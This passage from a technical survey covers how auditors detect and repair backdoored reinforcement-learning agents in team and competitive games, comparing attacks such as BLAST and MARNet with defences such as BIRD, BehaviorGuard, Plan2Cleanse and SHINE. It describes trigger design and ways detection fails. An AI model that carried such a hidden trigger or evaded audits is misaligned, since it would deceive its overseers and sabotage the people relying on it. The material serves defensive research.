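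Players also differ in how much they can influence the suspect. In *Backdoor Attacks on Multiagent Collaborative Systems*, Chen, Qiu and Zhang (2022) had one team member set off backdoors in its teammates. Because the teammates might not see the trigger, the researchers trained a separate policy to decide when that member should perform the trigger action. The policy received a higher reward when the teammates' next observations looked unfamiliar, and a penalty for each trigger action.

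The method uses two networks to measure how unfamiliar an observation is. One keeps its random starting parameters, and the other is trained to reproduce the first network's outputs on observations from ordinary games. The second network does this poorly on observations unlike those it was trained on, so a larger distance between the two outputs indicates a more unusual observation.

They tested their method from three seats in a team of seven marines, two marauders and a medivac, which heals the others. It worked well from the seat of a marauder or the medivac. From a marine's seat it did only about as well as a version of BackdooRL adapted to teams, and the teammates' observations hardly differed from those in ordinary games. An auditor with limited time should therefore start with the most influential seats, which an attacker also has reason to prefer.

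Before starting a long search, the auditor can check whether the probing policy's move affects what the suspect observes. They run the game from a saved state once with that move and once with an ordinary move, then compare the suspect's observations over the next few steps. If nothing changes, the suspect has not received a trigger from that move. Chen, Qiu and Zhang decided against comparing single steps in this way because it requires rewinding the simulator and misses delayed effects. An auditor who runs a tree search can already rewind, and comparing several steps catches some delayed effects.

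A fixed performing phase at the start of the game may also leave the probing policy in the wrong position to activate the backdoor. In one of the triggers used by Fang and colleagues, an enemy unit moves back and forth near the backdoored agent for five steps. Its horizontal offset from that agent must be between 0.98 and 1.00 at one step and between 0.68 and 0.70 at the next. To activate the backdoor, the researchers wait until an enemy unit happens to be in the right starting position. An auditor who searches from saved mid-game states could similarly choose states in which an opponent is close to the suspect. Fang and colleagues do not report how the agent responds to movements that almost match the trigger, so it is unclear how precisely an auditor would have to reproduce it.

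### Why the team's reward is a weaker signal

A probing policy that takes a teammate's place can lower the team's reward simply by playing badly. To measure how much of the loss comes from bad play, Chen, Qiu and Zhang had the misbehaving member play 128 games with untampered teammates and then 128 with backdoored ones.

| Battle and misbehaving member | Ordinary team | One misbehaving member, untampered teammates | One misbehaving member, backdoored teammates |
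|---|---|---|---|
| Team of three | 18.71 | 6.88 | 0.05 |
| Team of eight marines | 18.65 | 8.90 | 0.66 |
| Mixed team, marauder | 19.20 | 7.21 | 0.77 |
| Mixed team, medivac | 19.18 | 12.26 | 1.11 |

In the team of three, the average reward fell from 18.71 to 6.88 even though the teammates had no backdoors. This drop of 11.83 points is 63% of the full drop, and in the other battles the share was between 38% and 65%. An auditor who concluded from the team's falling reward that the teammates had backdoors would be wrong.

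The useful comparison is between the last two columns. An auditor with trusted teammates can replay the probing policy's moves with them and check whether the suspects do much worse. Without trusted teammates, the auditor can compare the effect of the probing policy's moves with that of equally unhelpful ones, such as random actions from the same seat.

Adding up the rewards of several agents also makes one agent's failure harder to detect. Suppose that each of eight agents contributes 2 points on average, with a standard deviation of 1, and that their results vary independently. If the suspect stops contributing, its own total falls by two standard deviations. The team's total has a standard deviation of $\sqrt{8} \approx 2.83$, so the same loss is only 0.7 standard deviations. The auditor would need about eight times as many replays to detect the loss as reliably from the team's total.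 This assumes that the other agents play as well as before. If the suspect's failure makes them play worse, the team's total will fall further.

In a game with several opponents and no teammates, the suspect has its own reward, but that reward may still fall because of the other opponents. They may attack more successfully because the probing policy has distracted the suspect, which could happen to any agent, even one without a backdoor. As in two-player games, independently trained agents can serve as a comparison.

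### One backdoored agent that brings down its team

BLAST puts a backdoor in only one agent on a team. Fang and colleagues started with a trained team, froze every agent except one, and retrained that agent. After the trigger, it earned a reward for harming its teammates' play over the next 20 or 40 steps.

The reward had two parts. One grew as the teammates' observations came closer to those recorded at the team's worst moments, and the other counted how many teammates changed their next action. In the eight-marine battle, an agent trained on the first part alone cut the win rate by 84.4%, while one trained on the second part alone cut it by only 16.4%. An agent trained on both parts, weighted equally, cut it by 96.7%.

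The next table shows results for teams trained with VDN, an algorithm that treats a team's value as the sum of its members' values.

| Team size | Wins, untampered team | Wins, backdoor but no trigger | Wins after trigger | Average reward, no trigger | Average reward after trigger |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 97.4% | 95.5% | 0% | 19.35 | 2.73 |
| 5 | 95.1% | 93.6% | 4.3% | 19.39 | 9.98 |
| 8 | 95.6% | 93.7% | 3.1% | 19.23 | 10.05 |

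After the trigger, the two larger teams lost nearly every battle, but their reward only halved because a losing team still earns points for the damage it does. An auditor should therefore record wins as well as rewards. Teams trained with MAPPO, a version of PPO for several agents, did somewhat better, still winning 13% to 18% of their battles.

In the battles that Fang and colleagues examined closely, the backdoored agent left the main fight but stayed within sight of its teammates. Some teammates moved to bad positions, and the team stopped concentrating its fire. The enemy killed all the teammates before it killed the backdoored agent. In these battles, a rule that flagged the first agent to collapse would flag an untampered one.

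Individual rewards do not solve this problem. In Pursuit, eight agents try to surround ten evaders, and each agent has its own reward. Fang and colleagues compared two games from the same seed and found that all the untampered agents had lower rewards during the attack. Most of their rewards did not recover soon afterwards, because the agents were by then in bad positions.

An auditor can look for the source by replacing one agent at a time with a trusted policy and replaying the trigger. If the team recovers only when agent 3 is replaced, agent 3 is probably responsible. In a team of identical units, the replacement could be a copy of another member's policy. This check is inferred from BLAST's design. It would fail against the attack by Chen, Qiu and Zhang, which puts backdoors in several teammates, because replacing one would leave the other backdoors in place.

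Testing agents one at a time can also miss a backdoor when the agents learn from each other. *Cooperative Backdoor Attack in Decentralized Reinforcement Learning with Theoretical Guarantee* (2024) describes several attackers who each hide one fragment of a backdoor in their own policy. An agent that learns from all of them acquires the complete backdoor. Because this agent may still be backdoored when each of the policies it learned from passes the test, the auditor should test it after training.

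### Defences that researchers have tested on teams

Fang and colleagues tested BLAST against three defences. Activation clustering and spectral signatures, both from work on classifiers, look for unusual patterns inside the network. In the eight-marine battle, neither could separate 950 samples with the backdoor active from 28,000 clean ones. The third defence, BIRD, reconstructs a trigger and looks for an abnormal drop in reward after it. BIRD detected the backdoor in only two of nine combinations of battle and training algorithm.

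Fang and colleagues attribute BIRD's failures to timing, since BLAST does its damage after the trigger instead of during it. But they do not report whether BIRD's reconstructed triggers activated the backdoor, so BIRD may have failed because it never found a working trigger. They also write that all existing defences assume an immediate response, although Guo and colleagues designed PolicyCleanse to monitor the reward for 50 steps after the opponent stops. BLAST's attack periods of 20 and 40 steps would fit within those 50 steps, so the harder problems for PolicyCleanse would probably be performing the precise trigger movement and separating the failure from ordinary defeats. Fang and colleagues did not test PolicyCleanse.

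BehaviorGuard, which monitors the agents' choices for drift, has had better results. Yu and colleagues tested it against MARNet, an attack on cooperating agents that uses a visual texture as its trigger. They compared win rates over 1,000 games for teams trained with the algorithms QMIX and COMA.

| Defence | QMIX, trigger | COMA, trigger | QMIX, no trigger | COMA, no trigger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
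| None | 21.9% | 35.7% | 99.1% | 95.1% |
| Further ordinary training | 82.6% | 82.3% | 98.6% | 95.7% |
| BIRD | 95.1% | 93.6% | 93.5% | 91.2% |
| SHINE | 98.6% | 88.1% | 98.7% | 95.8% |
| BehaviorGuard | 96.9% | 94.2% | 98.5% | 95.3% |

BehaviorGuard restored almost all of the lost wins without harming normal play, although SHINE did slightly better on QMIX. MARNet may be a relatively easy case for BehaviorGuard. According to Fang and colleagues, MARNet puts a backdoor in every agent and makes them all act badly as soon as they see the trigger, so drift should appear across the whole team at once.

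When only one agent is backdoored, detection depends on how the defender combines the agents' scores. Suppose one of eight agents has a drift score of 9 and the others have 0.5. The average is about 1.6, which might pass as normal, but the maximum is 9. The published algorithm doesn't specify how to combine the scores. Once it detects lasting drift in a team, it may correct any member's actions, so an alarm does not identify the backdoored agent.

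Yu and colleagues also tested an attack similar to BLAST, with a trigger made of other agents' movements. On a scale where 1 means full recovery, BehaviorGuard scored 0.953, SHINE 0.840 and BIRD 0.817. These scores measure recovery instead of detection, so BIRD could score well despite having missed seven of nine BLAST backdoors. BIRD's fine-tuning may also weaken a backdoor that it has not correctly identified.

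None of these experiments searches for a trigger by playing as another agent. The closest published case is Chen and colleagues' test of Plan2Cleanse in a simulated wireless network, where the probe controls one of several phones and the auditor watches another phone's connection.

Plan2Cleanse found triggers on most seeds in the wireless network, but that setting avoids the main difficulties of a team game. The suspect is the network's controller, which receives the phones' measurements directly, so the probe does not have to come into view. It is also the only suspect, with no trained teammates that could cause the failure instead. There appears to be no published test of PolicyCleanse, Plan2Cleanse or a similar search in a team game, so their detection rates in two-player games do not show how often they would find a backdoor in a team.

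## Repairing an agent once a trigger is found

After a successful search, the auditor has a set of pseudo-triggers that make the agent lose. If rejecting the agent is impractical, the auditor can train it further or override some of its actions during play.

### Fine-tuning on normal games

The simplest repair is to train the agent further on normal games. Wang and colleagues recorded 1,000 such games for each of their backdoored agents and trained the agent on them for 200 epochs (passes through the recordings). They then played 1,000 games in each setting to measure how often the agent won after the trigger. The last column of the table is calculated from their figures.

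| Game | Wins without trigger, before repair | Wins after trigger, before repair | Wins after trigger, fine-tuned | Share of the lost wins recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Run to Goal, ants | 49.9% | 23.8% | 39.0% | 58% |
| Run to Goal, humanoids | 47.1% | 9.9% | 5.0% | none |
| You Shall Not Pass | 49.9% | 17.0% | 23.8% | 21% |
| Sumo | 28.1% | 10.9% | 22.5% | 67% |

Fine-tuning helped in three games but made the humanoid racer worse, which Wang and colleagues attribute to overfitting. Another 500 epochs changed the win rates by less than about one percentage point, so more fine-tuning would not have fully repaired the agents.

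They suggest that fine-tuning strengthens the winning policy but can't make the agent forget the failing one, because normal games almost never contain the trigger. The training objective supports this. If fine-tuning uses behavioural cloning, as the original training did, it minimises $\sum \ell(\pi(s), a)$ over the states in the recordings. This sum is already small because a backdoored agent plays well in normal states, and it stays the same whatever the agent does after a trigger. The objective therefore suggests that any improvement in triggered games is a side effect of using the same parameters for both kinds of play.

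### Unlearning with relabelled games

Guo and colleagues added the missing situations to the training data. They first considered retraining the agent directly against the probing policy, but rejected this because it takes a lot of computation and makes the agent much weaker against normal opponents, since its skill came from long practice against copies of itself. The usual training algorithms also need a value network, which suppliers rarely publish.

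Their unlearning method works on recordings instead:

1. Play the pseudo-triggers against the agent and record the games in which it fails.
2. Replace the agent's actions in those recordings with good ones.
3. Record normal games in which the agent plays against itself.
4. Train the agent on both sets of recordings by behavioural cloning.

In step 2, the auditor looks for the sequence of actions that would have earned the agent the most reward:

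$$\hat{a}_0, \hat{a}_1, \dots = \arg\max_{a_0, a_1, \dots} \sum_{t} \gamma^{t} R(\hat{s}_t, a_t).$$

Here $\hat{s}_t$ is the state at step $t$ when the agent takes the new actions. Guo and colleagues solve this problem with a policy-gradient method. They add that an auditor who has a benign agent can instead run it on each recorded state and use the actions it outputs.

As an invented example, suppose a humanoid has one joint and $\gamma = 0.9$. Its opponent has just finished a pseudo-trigger, and in state $s$ the agent chose the action −0.8, which tipped it backwards. The auditor tries two other actions from $s$ and follows each with the best later actions it can find.

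| Action in state $s$ | Rewards over three steps | Discounted total |
|---|---|---|
| −0.8 (recorded) | +5, −5, −5 | −3.55 |
| 0.1 | +5, +5, −5 | 5.45 |
| 0.4 | +5, +5, +5 | 13.55 |

The auditor replaces the pair $(s, -0.8)$ with $(s, 0.4)$. If the distance $\ell$ is squared error, the agent's current response has a loss of $(-0.8 - 0.4)^2 = 1.44$, and training reduces that loss by moving the response toward 0.4. This state would never have come up in fine-tuning on normal games.

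Copying a benign agent's answers is simpler, but the recording still shows what happened after the bad action, so the later states are those of a robot that is already falling. The agent learns how to recover from a stumble but sees few examples of staying upright with the trigger still in its memory. The optimised sequence includes those examples. This difference is an inference from the two procedures, which Guo and colleagues do not compare. An auditor with a trustworthy benign agent of equal strength could also just use that agent.

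### How well unlearning works

Unlearning achieved a win rate at least 3 percentage points higher than fine-tuning in every game, with the same number of training samples. In Run to Goal with ants, the repaired agent did better than a benign one against the triggering opponent. Guo and colleagues suggest this is because the opponent spends much of its time on trigger movements, which the repaired agent has learned to handle.

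The training used only pseudo-triggers, but these agents were tested against the attacker's opponent. Their improvement is therefore evidence that unlearning a pseudo-trigger also weakens the response to the real trigger.

To find out how many pseudo-triggers the repair needs, they picked a backdoored agent at random, trained it for 20 epochs with different numbers of them, and averaged the results over 10 runs. About 1,500 were enough for the best result in most games. In Run to Goal with ants, performance got worse beyond 1,000.

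The mix of recordings may explain the difference. If each pseudo-trigger came from one game, the ants' 1,000 pseudo-triggers made up about 9% of their data, alongside 10,000 normal games. The other agents had 1,500 pseudo-triggers and 100,000 normal games, so their share was only 1.5%. Too large a share of triggered games might pull the ant away from good normal play. An auditor could test this by adding normal games in proportion to the pseudo-triggers, which Guo and colleagues do not report doing.

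The repair took close to two hours per agent with parallel computation, much less than the search that supplied the pseudo-triggers.

Chen and colleagues got a weaker result when they ran the same method on their own humanoids. Unlearning raised the win rate after a trigger from 34.7% to 39.7%, while a benign agent won 47.0% against the same triggers, so unlearning recovered about 41% of the lost wins. They trained on 50,000 pairs of states and actions, or about 830 games at 60 steps each, whereas Guo and colleagues recorded 100,000 normal games for a humanoid. The smaller data set may partly explain the weaker result.

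### Replanning during play

Plan2Cleanse leaves the agent's parameters unchanged and intervenes when the opponent starts to do something dangerous. The tree search has already produced verified trigger sequences, and Chen and colleagues mark the Voronoi cell around each action in them as dangerous. They also mark the states a few steps before the failure, so that the defence can act before the trigger is complete.

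At each step of a real match, the program checks whether the opponent's action falls in a dangerous region. If it doesn't, the agent plays as usual. If it does, the program simulates 500 short continuations from the current state. For the first three steps of each continuation, it adds a little random noise to the agent's actions, with a standard deviation of 0.1. After that, the agent's own policy plays on. Each continuation gets the score

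$$\sum_{j=1}^{H} \gamma^{j-1} r_j,$$

where $r_j$ is the agent's reward and $H$ is the number of simulated steps. The agent then carries out the first action of the best continuation. One of the 500 contains no noise during these first steps, so the agent's original choice stays in the running.

| Agent facing the trigger | Wins, humanoids | Wins, ants |
|---|---|---|
| Backdoored, no repair | 34.7% | no exact figure |
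| Backdoored, unlearning | 39.7% | 40.3% |
| Backdoored, replanning | 53.3% | 31.3% |
| Benign | 47.0% | no exact figure |

Replanning was clearly better for humanoids and unlearning for ants. Chen and colleagues attribute the ant result to triggers whose effects are subtler and more spread out. The short planning horizon may also contribute. Ants lose slowly and their reward changes little when they fall, so good and bad actions may lead to nearly the same reward over the four or five steps that are planned. A humanoid's reward drops sharply as soon as it is down, so the drop can fall within even a short plan. The explanation based on the planning horizon is an inference from the rewards and the settings.

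The noise also limits what replanning can find, since every candidate is close to the action the triggered agent would have taken. If the right action for a joint is five standard deviations away, 500 random draws will almost certainly miss it. Replanning can then correct the agent only over several steps. For humanoids, noise that carried over from one step to the next worked better than independent noise, perhaps because it pushes the agent in the same direction for longer.

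An LSTM agent also keeps the trigger in its memory after the opponent returns to normal play. Chen and colleagues hand control back to the agent at that point because they consider the system to be back in a normal state. That may not be true with a BackdooRL agent, because its attacker trained it to keep failing after the trigger ends. An auditor could clear the agent's memory before handing back control, or keep replanning until the agent's own choices look normal again. The published tests don't include either remedy.

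The check is also hard to use in practice in competitive games because it requires the opponent's action, meaning the forces in the opponent's joints, and an agent in a match observes only the resulting positions. Outside the simulator, someone would have to estimate those forces from the opponent's movement, and the estimate would arrive a step late.

### What replanning costs

For both bodies, each intervention takes about 2,000 simulated steps, which Chen and colleagues calculate as 500 continuations of four steps each. But their list of settings gives a horizon of five steps, which would make the total 2,500. A longer horizon brought humanoids little extra benefit.

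They describe replanning as comparable to the 50,000 pairs used for unlearning, but this holds only for a short time. Replanning reaches 50,000 simulated steps after 25 interventions and uses more in every match where the opponent tries a trigger, whereas an agent repaired by unlearning plays at its usual speed.

The time available for replanning depends on the task. In the simulated wireless network, where an intervention takes about 50 simulated steps, replanning took 26 milliseconds on average on a desktop computer. Network controllers of this kind have between 10 milliseconds and 1 second to respond. Chen and colleagues do not report a replanning time for the robots, which need 40 times as many simulated steps. A robot that chooses 50 actions a second has 20 milliseconds for each.

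Replanning worked well on the network. It kept the backdoored controllers' average data rate above 11.5 gigabytes per second, even when their backdoors responded less readily to the trigger, compared with 12.1 for a benign controller under attack. Unlearning recovered less, and the gap widened as the backdoors became less responsive. The search used with unlearning had also found far fewer of the triggers for these less responsive backdoors, so the gap reflects differences in detection as well as repair.

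### Why a repaired agent can beat a benign one

With replanning, the backdoored humanoid won 53.3% of its games, compared with 47.0% for a benign agent. Chen and colleagues take this to mean that replanning removes the backdoor's effect and also steadies the humanoid's movement. However, the comparison is uneven because only the replanning agent could try out 500 continuations in a simulator before it moved. Looking ahead would probably help any agent, with or without a backdoor.

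Chen and colleagues report no test of a benign agent that replans at the same moments. If such an agent won 60% of its games, planning alone would add 13 points, and the backdoored agent, at 53.3%, would still be almost 7 points short of a full repair. If the benign agent stayed at 47%, planning would have no general benefit, and the backdoored agent's success would be harder to explain. Without this comparison, the 18.6-point gain over the unrepaired agent is a good measure of how useful replanning is, but not of how much of the backdoor's effect it removes.

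### SHINE: learning from games the attacker has already won

*SHINE* (Yuan, Guo and colleagues, 2024) starts from games in which the trigger has already appeared. It fits a model that predicts each game's result and identifies the steps that contributed most to a defeat. At those steps, it looks for the smallest set of observed features that still makes the agent choose the same action. For a backdoor set off by an opponent, these features should describe the opponent's trigger movement. SHINE then retrains the agent with PPO in the same environment. The retraining raises the agent's reward but limits how much its action probabilities can change, with a separate limit for states that appear free of the trigger.

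They tested this on BackdooRL agents with a motionless opponent as the trigger and compared it with direct retraining. Direct retraining uses ordinary PPO in the environment where the trigger appears. Each figure is an average over 1,000 games.

| Game | Environment | Before repair | Direct retraining | SHINE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| You Shall Not Pass | With triggers | 17.9% | 27.8% | 48.2% |
| You Shall Not Pass | Without triggers | 49.8% | 38.4% | 49.5% |
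| Sumo | With triggers | 10.4% | 23.6% | 32.4% |
| Sumo | Without triggers | 29.3% | 23.5% | 33.5% |
| Run to Goal, ants | With triggers | 16.2% | 37.6% | 52.4% |
| Run to Goal, ants | Without triggers | 52.0% | 51.0% | 52.9% |

SHINE brought the agents back to about their normal level in all three games. Direct retraining did no better than Wang and colleagues' fine-tuning in Run to Goal with ants, and only slightly better in the other two, even though the retraining games contained the trigger. This suggests that putting triggers into the training data is not enough, and that the agent also needs a clear signal about which response to change, which relabelling provides directly. The evidence is limited because the two experiments used different agents and training methods.

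Yuan and colleagues also ran SHINE on clean agents, and the agents' win rates changed by at most about one percentage point. An auditor who can't decide whether an agent has a backdoor could therefore apply the repair.

The evidence for SHINE is mixed. Chen and colleagues could not reproduce its published performance on Atari games, even after using the official code, tuning the settings and exchanging several emails with the first author. They did not test it on the competitive games, so their failure is only indirect evidence against the results above.

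SHINE's main drawback is that it needs games already lost to the attacker. Yuan and colleagues call it a postmortem defence, though they point out that 20 lost games were enough in their test on Pong. An auditor who has found pseudo-triggers could play them against the agent to produce the lost games in advance. This is an inference from the two methods, and nobody has reported testing it. SHINE also takes longer than unlearning, averaging 12 hours to identify the trigger and 5 to retrain the agent on one graphics card.

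### Choosing a repair

The choice of repair method depends largely on whether the auditor has access to the agent's parameters. An auditor who can only send observations and receive actions has to use replanning or another method that corrects actions during play, such as BehaviorGuard. Replanning needs a fast simulator wherever the agent is in use, and it must be able to start from the match's current state. This may make replanning impractical if the agent runs on a small onboard computer.

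If the owner has access to the agent's parameters, unlearning is the natural first attempt after a search, because the search has already produced the pseudo-triggers and the training takes a few hours. SHINE has stronger published results on opponent-triggered backdoors, but the two methods have not been compared directly on the same agents. SHINE makes most sense when the agent has already failed in use and the owner has recordings of the defeats. Fine-tuning on normal games is a poor choice for a known backdoor, since it helped little in one game and did harm in another.

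An auditor could also combine unlearning with replanning. Unlearning would weaken the response to all the movements it affects, and replanning would guard against the known triggers that still work. The auditor would have to search for triggers again between the two steps, because unlearning may change which regions endanger the agent.

### Checking the repair

The first check on a repaired agent is its win rate in normal games, because repair can lower it. In You Shall Not Pass, direct retraining raised the win rate after the trigger by about 10 points but lowered the win rate in normal games by about 11. Measuring small changes takes many games. Near a win rate of 50%, two sets of 1,000 games will differ by up to 4.4 points through chance alone in 95% of comparisons. Detecting a difference of 3 points takes at least 2,100 games for each agent. Playing the original and repaired agents from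 the same seeds can reduce the noise.

For replanning, this check shows whether the program steps in when it shouldn't. Chen and colleagues report that replanning did not harm clean play, but their scores for this come from Atari, where the averages without a trigger stayed at exactly 1.000 in Pong and 22.93 in Breakout because replanning never started. Opponents in a robot game move in far more varied ways, and some normal movements may fall in a dangerous region.

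Next, the auditor should test the agent on pseudo-triggers that were not used in the repair. One probing policy can produce hundreds of nearly identical sequences from the same seed, so dividing the pseudo-triggers at random would put close copies in both the training set and the test set. Holding out whole seeds is safer. With 1,500 pseudo-triggers from 60 seeds, for example, the auditor could train on those from 48 seeds and test on the rest.

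If a benign agent is available, the auditor should compare the repaired agent's win rate with the benign agent's against the same sequences. An opponent that wastes its first 30 steps on odd movements should be easier to beat than one that plays properly, so a repaired agent that wins 50% of such games may look normal while still failing in some of them. The auditor should also count falls and ties, because a repair could turn defeats into ties without restoring good play.

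The third check is to search the repaired agent again with new seeds and new probing policies. Gleave and colleagues found that a runner retrained against one adversary lost to the next, and Tseng and colleagues saw the same with KataGo. The auditor should run some searches from scratch and start others from the old probing policies, which may need only a small change to succeed again. If the search fails on 60 randomly chosen seeds, it would probably succeed on less than 4.9% of all seeds, at 95% confidence.

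When the repair is replanning, the new search for triggers must be run against the agent and the replanning program together, because searching the agent alone would find the old triggers. With 1,000 episodes per seed and ten interventions per episode, replanning alone would need 20 million simulated steps for each seed. Guo and colleagues, Chen and colleagues, and Yuan and colleagues measure their repairs by how well the agent performs when triggers are present, and none reports a new search on a repaired agent.

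### Why the true trigger may survive

An agent can pass the test on held-out pseudo-triggers and still respond to the attacker's trigger. The backdoor responds more strongly to the exact trigger than to movements that resemble it, so a repair just strong enough to stop the weaker responses may leave the strongest one in place.

In a simplified example with invented numbers, the network adds up evidence for the trigger and starts to fail when the total exceeds 1. The true trigger scores 3, and the pseudo-triggers score between 1.2 and 1.8. Training on the pseudo-triggers lowers all the scores by 1. The pseudo-triggers now score between 0.2 and 0.8, so none of them works, but the true trigger scores 2 and still makes the agent lose. A real network is more complicated, but the partial recovery that Chen and colleagues measured is consistent with this example.

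In this case, a fresh search is also less informative than the original one. The first search succeeded because many movements near the trigger also caused a failure, which guided the search. The repair stops those movements from causing a failure. Any remaining trigger may be a small target with no nearby failures to guide the search, much like a hard-coded backdoor that requires an exact match. This is an inference from how the search works.

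The pseudo-triggers may also lie some distance from the real trigger, as they did for ants, so that training on them only weakly changes the agent's response to the real one. An agent can contain a second backdoor, but SHINE assumes there is only one, and a search that stops at its first success may never find the other. If the attacker wrote the switch into the program around the network, retraining the normal policy changes neither the switch nor the failing policy.

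An auditor can broaden the repair by training on versions of each pseudo-trigger with larger changes to the movements, different lengths and different starting positions. It also helps to keep sequences that made the agent stumble without failing, since they may be partway to a trigger that the search never reached. After each round of training, the auditor can search again and add anything new it finds. Repeated rounds did not fully protect KataGo, so the auditor should reserve some seeds and search methods for a final test.
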